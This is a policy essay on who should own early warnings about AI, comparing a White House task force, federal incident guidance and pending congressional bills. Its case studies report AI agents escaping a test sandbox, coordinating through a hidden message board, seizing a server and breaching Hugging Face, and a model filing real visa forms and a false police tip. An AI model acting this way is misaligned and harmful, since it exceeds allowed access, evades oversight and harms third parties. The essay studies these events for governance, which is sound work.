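# Proposals to give AI early warnings a clear owner

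## What it means to own a warning, and how to test a design

An early warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is evidence that a serious harm may be coming, received while there is still time to reduce that harm. Such evidence now comes from many sources. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, monitor their own systems. Outside groups measure what the systems can do, government institutes test some of them, and sometimes the people affected are the first to notice a problem. Governments have done much less to settle who must act on a warning.

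Several arrangements, some already in force and others only proposed, would give AI warnings an owner or something close to one. They include the White House task force of October 2026, the reporting laws of California and New York, the European Union's AI Office, and the standing council proposed by Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

An owner here means a body or official that must receive a warning, judge it, decide whether to act, and answer for that decision. Many warnings turn out to be false or trivial, so an official who examines one, decides not to act and gives reasons has done the job. A laboratory that publishes a worrying measurement does not own the warning, and neither does an agency that files the measurement away.

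A damp stain appears on the ceiling of a shared stairwell, where every resident walks under it. The family on the top floor assumes the landlord knows, the landlord leaves repairs to a managing agent, and the agent sends a plumber only after a written request. A visiting electrician mentions the stain to someone on the second floor, who agrees that it looks bad. When the plaster falls, a dozen people can truthfully say they saw it coming, and none of them has broken a rule. The building needed a publicly named person responsible for leaks, not more knowledge of the stain. Under such a rule, the agent inspects any reported leak within a week, can hire a plumber without asking, and writes to the residents if the decision is to wait.

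### 2008 and early 2020

In the 2008 financial crisis, the most important single power to act on the warnings belonged to the Federal Reserve, and that was not enough. People often describe the crisis as a case of warnings that nobody owned, and this is partly right. Several federal agencies and the states shared the supervision of American mortgage lending, and none of them was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, found many warnings: an explosion in risky subprime lending, house prices rising at an unsustainable pace, and widespread reports of predatory lending. Senior officials knew about the housing bubble, or at least argued about it, but did not recognise that its collapse could threaten the entire system. The Commission rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked power.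 It called the Federal Reserve "the one entity empowered" to stem the flow of toxic mortgages, which the Fed could have done by setting prudent lending standards, but did not.

The first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic are a better example of a warning without an owner. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert its rules then allowed. Those rules, the International Health Regulations, required countries to report dangerous outbreaks and let the WHO's director-general decide whether to declare an emergency. But they left each government free to choose its response and set no deadline for choosing one. Many governments delayed, and in 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry the WHO's member states had requested, called February 2020 a lost month.

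### Five questions for any design

The two episodes went wrong at different points, which is a reason to take ownership apart and ask about each piece separately.

1. Receipt: must warnings reach this body? An address to which people may write is weaker than a law under which somebody must write to it.
2. Assessment: must the body judge a warning by a deadline? Without a date, an official can leave a file open for ever and never technically ignore it.
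3. Power: can the body order action, or trigger it? Triggering counts. Whoever pulls a fire alarm does not need to drive the engine, so long as the engine has to come.
4. Answerability: must the body explain inaction, and to whom? The strictest version is a rule of "act or explain", under which the addressee of a warning must follow it or state, publicly or to an overseer, why it will not.
5. Durability: would the arrangement survive a change of government or a budget cut? A new president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon. Repealing a statute takes a majority in a legislature, though starving the office of money may take less.

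In the following sections, a "duty to respond" means a legal obligation to assess a warning and then either act or give reasons for not acting, usually by a deadline. A body can have this duty with very little power to act, and it can also have that power without using it, as the Federal Reserve did before 2008.

These five questions were written for this comparison and do not come from any statute or standards body. A reader could reasonably add others, such as what a design costs or how often a body raises false alarms. The questions also leave open whether one owner is better than several. A single owner makes it clear who should act, but no one else is responsible for catching that owner's mistakes. Having several owners gives a warning more chances to be acted on, though each may wait for the others. Finance before 2008 had a further problem because firms could choose their preferred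 regulator, in what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called a "race to the weakest supervisor".

There is little evidence of how well any of these designs performs. Each has at best a few precedents, meaning earlier bodies in finance or pandemic preparedness with a similar structure. The record of those precedents is skewed towards failures, because governments hold inquiries into disasters and hardly ever into disasters that somebody prevented. After a crash, it is also easier to identify the correct warning than it was when officials were reading it alongside the mistaken ones. Members of an inquiry can also disagree about its findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault* reports that the four Republicans on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission challenged the conclusions of its six Democrats, and that one of the Republicans, Peter Wallison, wrote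 a 108-page dissent. Finance and pandemics are also poor guides to AI. Bank supervisors have mandatory accounts and a legal right to inspect the firm, while much of the public measurement of AI comes from organisations with neither.

The later sections compare the designs by applying each one to the same two warnings from 2026. These are an incident warning, which arises from a single event, and a trend warning, which arises from many measurements over time with no single event to report.

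### The incident warning: OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work on their own over many steps) broke into its systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and had meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet. They reached the internet anyway and went looking for the answers to the test. The fullest chronology is in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, so it is largely the company's own account, although the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings.

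The first signs came two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to break through an internal server to reach the internet. Fortune (2026), relaying an account of a conference talk by OpenAI staff, gives the date as 7 May. Over the following days agents began leaving notes for one another on the same server, which became a kind of message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation and identified the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

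On 5 July, after the server failed under the load, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and on 6 July told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. On 8 July agents got onto the internet again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

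Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent and reported the matter to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Its staff began to follow the right lead only after a new alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found credentials that matched the stolen ones, told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" in a statement quoted by Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model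 mainly responsible.

This was partly a failure of detection, but people at OpenAI had seen the forbidden internet access in May, the message board in June and the captured server in early July. Each group dealt with the part it saw. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its repair plan includes centralising incident response, which gives such warnings an owner inside the company.

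Several facts limit how much weight the episode should bear. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and the main culprit was a prototype that it never meant to release. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. But the company also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and expects attackers to use such groups on purpose. The disclosure of 21 July came too late to be an early warning for Hugging Face, though it was one for everybody else. The useful dates for testing a design are therefore 27 June, 5 July and 20 July. For each date, the test is who outside the company would have had to hear, and what they could have done by the next one.

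### The trend warning: a doubling every 3.6 months

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They wrote the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. This trend matters as a warning, even though it does no harm itself, because a system that can complete a long technical project alone needs less human help to do damage, and because such projects include research on AI itself, which could speed up later AI development.

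"Length" has a particular meaning here, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, *p*, against the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

The constants *a* and *b* differ between agents. The "50% time horizon" is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half. It measures task difficulty rather than speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. Such an agent also cannot do everything a person does in two hours, since the test tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score.

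The speed of the trend seems more certain than its level. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis lacked the data to test one possible bias, that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

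The strongest objection concerns how well the chart reflects ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If real work followed METR's doubling rate, a gap of that size would amount to a delay of about a year and a half, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. METR's own results partly support this objection. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, none of the designs was good enough, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before. METR also acknowledged that most of the human times in its new set of tasks are estimates. These findings don't invalidate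 the warning, but they do mean that somebody has to judge it rather than just forward the chart to an inbox.

A reporting rule would probably have caught the Hugging Face intrusion. Such rules name a kind of event, a party that must report it and a time limit, and the intrusion affected an identifiable company's systems on known dates. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Whether a given rule would have covered the earlier signs of 27 June depends on its wording. The doubling trend gives developers no comparable event to report, because a new model scoring somewhat higher than the last one is not an incident. METR noticed the trend, but it is not a developer, and it chooses what to measure. It also cautions that it has limited capacity, skips some releases and should not serve as a complete record of the most capable models.

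Lawmakers could address the gap by requiring regular capability reports, or by writing into law a threshold, such as a horizon of 100 hours, at which some duty begins. Uncertainty in measuring the horizon would make the date of crossing uncertain too. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found would move that date by more than four months in either direction. If the trend holds, horizons will also grow to about 1.8 times their length between a warning and the end of a 90-day deadline for answering it, and to ten times their length if the reply takes a year.

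## The White House task force of October 2026

No US federal statute names an owner for warnings about AI. The current arrangement relies on presidential directions, including Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. Order 14409 divided its work among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

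Part of that work was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, whose scope narrowed in August. A clearinghouse of this kind collects reports of security flaws and passes them to people who can fix them, so it deals with the flaw more than with whoever found it. On 6 July OpenAI told a software maker about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. A copy of that report sent to a clearinghouse would have revealed a flaw in a server product, but not necessarily that AI agents had used it to take control of a server inside OpenAI. The White House set up a different body in the autumn for that kind of news.

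### The Force and its 120 days

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The name follows a 29 September order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

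The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. A report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities is due within 120 days of that date, by about 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

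Michael is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on an accord that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account obtained by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force is supposed to work out what the government's responsibility is, but it was already handling incidents before it had a charter.

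### Twenty visa applications

The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the model had filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The official added that nobody had hacked or compromised the department's systems.

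Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, contacted the State Department on 8 October and the Force the next day. The Force's leaders replied with a public statement to every AI company. They said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and that the process was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. But the leaders did not name a penalty for a company that does not disclose incidents, or explain how they would enforce the demand.

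They also left open when "immediately" begins. The government learned of the May application more than four months after the model filed it, but within about two weeks of Anthropic's discovering it. In another case from the same batch, a Claude model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic noticed in late September. The police, who heard in early October, complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery would have saved them a few days at most, and a company with poor monitoring might never trigger it. Counting from the event instead would give companies a reason to look harder, but it would also put them in breach over incidents they had not yet discovered.

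Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as having minimal real-world impact and ranks them well below the cybersecurity incidents the company had disclosed in July and September. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of them were government agencies. Yet the task force's leaders had told Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". One part of the government therefore wanted full publicity, while other public bodies may well have asked for discretion. A reporting system has to settle whose request a company should follow.

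### What the October guidance asks for

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The ninth is to notify the government.

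The document's definitions may stay in use longer than the rest of it. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies do not treat behaviour caused by an attacker, for instance through hidden instructions planted where the agent would read them, as the primary cause of a control incident. They define a control incident by its source, the AI system, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking, as when an agent makes a payment nobody authorised.

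The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is useful for early warning, because a rule that applies only after damage to a third party leaves less time to reduce the harm. Hoefer notes that GovAI, a research organisation, has also recommended that reporting regimes cover near-misses. The new terms describe the visa case well, since nobody attacked the model or told it to use the live website.

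Besides notification, the agencies want companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance yet on sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models.

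Sorting the reports could be harder than collecting them. In late September AI companies were investigating "tens of thousands" of security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). If 20,000 reports reached Washington and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or roughly a year for five people, which a government can afford. But an important report might go unread for months unless somebody ranked the reports as they came in, and the three agencies list a severity scale among their areas for future work. In the meantime, companies can make up their own scales, which will be hard to compare.

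The division of responsibilities is also not yet settled. In May more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists sharing information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as work to be done.

Companies have a legal reason to disclose little in their reports. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In November the administration moved to limit liability for companies that report. How much this helps depends on the limit's legal form. The executive branch can promise not to use a report in its own enforcement, but keeping that report out of a private lawsuit or a state's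 case normally requires legislation.

The arrangement also includes outside auditors, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. The October guidance already advises companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators. An auditor might have asked about OpenAI's message board in June. But the government would benefit only if the auditor's findings reached an official as well as the client.

### Who has to answer a report

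Of the five tests, the Force does best on receipt, but even there the obligation to report is weak. The leaders' statement of 9 October cites a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but no statute. Stan reports that Trump has called the September accord "morally binding". A company that hid an incident would therefore break a promise and anger the White House, but it might not break any federal law, though California and New York have their own reporting laws. The reporting channels are also split. Michael is building one, and the October guidance opens others to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Unless one office has to pass reports to the rest, each could reasonably assume that another is dealing with them.

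The arrangement fails the assessment test because no official has to judge a report by any date. In the full statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce, every specific duty falls on companies: to disclose, cooperate, repair and prevent a repeat. Voluntary guidance cannot create a duty to judge reports, and the 120-day deadline applies to the Force's general study of AI. So nobody in the federal government currently has a duty to respond to a report.

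The Force has no announced powers of its own, but its members and their colleagues have plenty. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that the order forced a shutdown of the company's top systems. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In this case, a warning quickly led to binding action. Ferguson's FTC may also be able to act, because it can pursue companies for deceptive conduct, which might include publicly promising to report incidents and then hiding them. No such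 policy has been announced. In both cases the power belongs to a department or commission under an existing law, and the Force would have to persuade that body to use it.

The Force answers to the president. Nothing published so far requires it to explain to Congress or the public why it did not act on a warning. Its leaders run agencies that congressional committees oversee, so a committee could summon one of them to explain, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

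The Force does not seem durable, since Trump created it with an announcement and could end it the same way, but the history of similar bodies makes this less certain.

### Two earlier bodies with a president behind them

President Reagan created the President's Working Group on Financial Markets by executive order in March 1988, five months after the stock market crash of October 1987. The Treasury secretary chaired it. The other members were the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. Like the Force, it had a short first deadline of 60 days. In May 1988 the group recommended coordinated trading halts when share prices fall too fast, and by that October the exchanges had adopted them. This was a good start for a body with no power to make rules, though the group was responding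 to a crash that everyone had just seen.

Ten years later the group faced a warning about something that had not yet happened. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, published a paper asking whether the fast-growing market in privately negotiated derivatives needed more oversight. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. The other three principals publicly opposed her the same day, and Congress then froze the CFTC's rule-making on the subject. In November 1999, after Born had left, the working group recommended exempting much of this market from the law that governs futures, and in 2000 Congress passed an act that largely did so. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later called the act a key turning point on the way to the 2008 crisis.

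The group did see some dangers. In 1999, after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, it recommended that hedge funds disclose more. But its guidelines of February 2007 relied mainly on investors and lenders to restrain such funds. It issued its policy statement on the mortgage turmoil on 13 March 2008, one day before the Federal Reserve arranged emergency funding for the investment bank Bear Stearns. The group included every relevant federal official except the banking supervisors outside the Fed, and it had access to the president. But it had no duty to examine a member's warning on the merits, and three members could suppress a warning from the fourth.

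However, the working group was still publishing reports in 2021, under its seventh president and with no statutory basis. An executive order can survive for decades if no president finds it inconvenient, so survival is perhaps not a sign of strength.

The White House Coronavirus Task Force was much shorter-lived. The White House announced it on 29 January 2020, the day before the WHO declared its emergency, so the United States had a named body at the start of what the Independent Panel called the lost month. Alex Azar, the health secretary, chaired it. His department contained both the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which made the first test kits, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to authorise tests. Many of the CDC's kits were found to be faulty early in February, but the FDA did not let qualified laboratories start using their own tests ahead of its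 review until 29 February. The FDA's commissioner was not an original member of the task force.

On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and that the disruption to daily life might be severe. The next day Trump predicted that the number of known cases would soon be close to zero, and put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the task force in place of Azar. Pence had more authority across the government, and the task force expanded to include the FDA. But this changed the owner of the warning a month into the emergency, and national guidelines on social distancing did not appear until 16 March. Azar's task force had formed quickly and was close to the president, but it still did not notice in time that the country could not test for the disease.

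### What speed buys

The main argument for a presidential body is speed. Congress has several bills that would create a regulator for frontier AI, but none has become law. The Force was instructing companies five days after it was announced. In an emergency, a body whose chair can telephone the president can also respond faster than one that must first schedule a vote. The Force can bring together intelligence, defence and consumer protection officials, and a director of national intelligence can read classified evidence that an outside council might never see.

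The recent incidents may not have called for many new institutions. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that they came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented, and not from models outwitting the people in charge of them. If that is right, quick advice on sandboxes may prevent more harm than a slowly built agency. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. A voluntary standard also leaves open who checks whether companies follow it.

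The first objection to the Force is that it wants companies to send it frank accounts of their own failures, and at least one of them fears the government. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that Anthropic's securities filing lists the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by government bodies because of its political engagement. Companies include even unlikely risks in securities filings, so the passage is weak evidence that the government will target Anthropic. But a company that believes it could be targeted has some reason to write a cautious report, and the June export controls are unlikely to have reassured Anthropic.

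The Force's two jobs can also conflict. Trump told it to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans from the technology. Reagan's order likewise told the working group to protect both the competitiveness and the integrity of financial markets, and in 1999 the group justified its advice on derivatives partly by the need to keep that business in the United States. An official with both jobs may honestly decide that a vague warning doesn't justify slowing down an industry. Because that decision will sometimes be correct, it matters whether the official has to write down the reasons for it.

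### The Force and the two sample warnings

If the Force and the October guidance had existed in the summer of 2026, the incident warning could have reached the Force on any of three dates. What people at OpenAI knew by 27 June probably meets the definition of a control incident, or at least of a near-miss. But the definition includes the word "significant", and the on-call staff had just advised that the run could continue. People who saw no need to stop the test would have been unlikely to volunteer a report about it to the White House.

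The case was clear by 5 July, because agents had taken administrator-level control of a server. A report that day would have given officials two days before testing resumed and six before the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems. They could have pressed OpenAI to keep the agents switched off, but they could hardly have warned Hugging Face, since nobody yet knew it would be the target.

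A central recipient would have been most useful in the days before 20 July. From 16 July Hugging Face knew of the attack but not whose agent was behind it, and OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July. An official with reports from both companies might have made it in an afternoon, if law enforcement had passed on Hugging Face's report and OpenAI had sent its own. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion itself, so the benefit would have been stopping the agents sooner and warning other possible targets.

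The arrangement offers much less for the trend warning. Michael's system is for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems, and METR's doubling trend is none of these. METR could send its report to the Force, but no one there would have to read it. The study of "model control and accountability" by the president's science advisers might cover the trend, and so might the framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities that the White House announced in the summer. But the White House chose not to publish the framework, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a threshold at which anybody must act.

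The 120-day window is slightly longer than the trend's doubling time. In its February report, the Force could recommend that someone keep tracking the trend after that, and decide who should do it.

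## A lead agency with a duty to respond

Congress could hand the Force's work to a permanent agency. In the fullest version of this design, developers must send their warnings to one agency, which has power over the developers and a duty to respond by a set date. Such a duty is unusual, because legislatures usually leave regulators free not to use their powers. The Federal Reserve, for example, had that freedom with its power over mortgage lending, which it neglected.

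*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would each put a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Whether a warning has a clear owner depends largely on whether a bill says that an official who receives it "shall" or "may" act on it.

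### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Four kinds of event qualify:

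- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

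The government's own obligations are lighter. The Under Secretary "shall review" every report from a developer, but the bill sets no deadline. The Secretary "may" then suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it whenever a new review of the facts supports doing so. The orders can cover models that a company uses only internally. A violation costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for ten years.

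The deadlines in the July text protect companies from government delay better than they protect the public. A developer under an order can ask the Secretary to lift it and must get an answer within 14 days, but an evaluator who refers an imminent catastrophe to the Secretary has no right to an answer. To issue an order, the Secretary must state its basis in writing and send a copy to four congressional committees within three days, but the Secretary does not have to document a decision not to issue one. From 2028 Congress would get a yearly summary of incidents, but it would be hard to trace what happened to any single warning because the summary would be anonymised and aggregated. One more sentence in the bill could close most of this gap, for instance by giving the Secretary ten days after a referral to issue an order or send the same committees a written reason for declining.

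The bill's wording supports the complaint in the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Under Secretary's post rests on a line in the list of definitions, the bill sets aside no money for staff, and the fees it would collect from developers would cover only the cost of keeping a register of those developers. A forerunner from June would have written Commerce's existing testing centre into law with $100 million a year, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office.

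*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, identifies a different mismatch. Three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm, so the government would hear about many incidents, but it could stop a model only over a very large danger. The low threshold for reporting suits early warning. However, an official who had read a worrying report could order little short of an emergency suspension, except a new outside assessment of one of the largest developers.

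Trahan revised the bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision still relies on outside evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws.

### SAFE and MONITOR

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, depends less on companies noticing their own problems. It would require incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one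 that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft gives further powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has used the abbreviation CAISSI since the autumn. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of it would start only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. As they describe SAFE, the government would not have to use any of these powers, although companies would have firm duties.

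Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, relies on independent verification organisations, as FRONTIER does, but would also require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

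If an official neglects a file under FRONTIER, a dangerous model keeps running. Under MONITOR, which requires a licence for release, the same neglect keeps a new model from being released, so the company that built it will press for a decision. The licence requirement therefore has much of the effect of a duty to respond without creating one. However, harmless and useful models must wait in the same queue, and officials may become too cautious because they will hear more about a bad approval than about a needless delay. A licence to release also does little about a model that causes trouble before release.

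An order to stop a model also works only if somebody can stop it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill to address this. Their AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

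### Anthropic's threshold

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

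Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the July FRONTIER Act but differs in procedure. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary issues an order that takes effect at once, and a court can review a final order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

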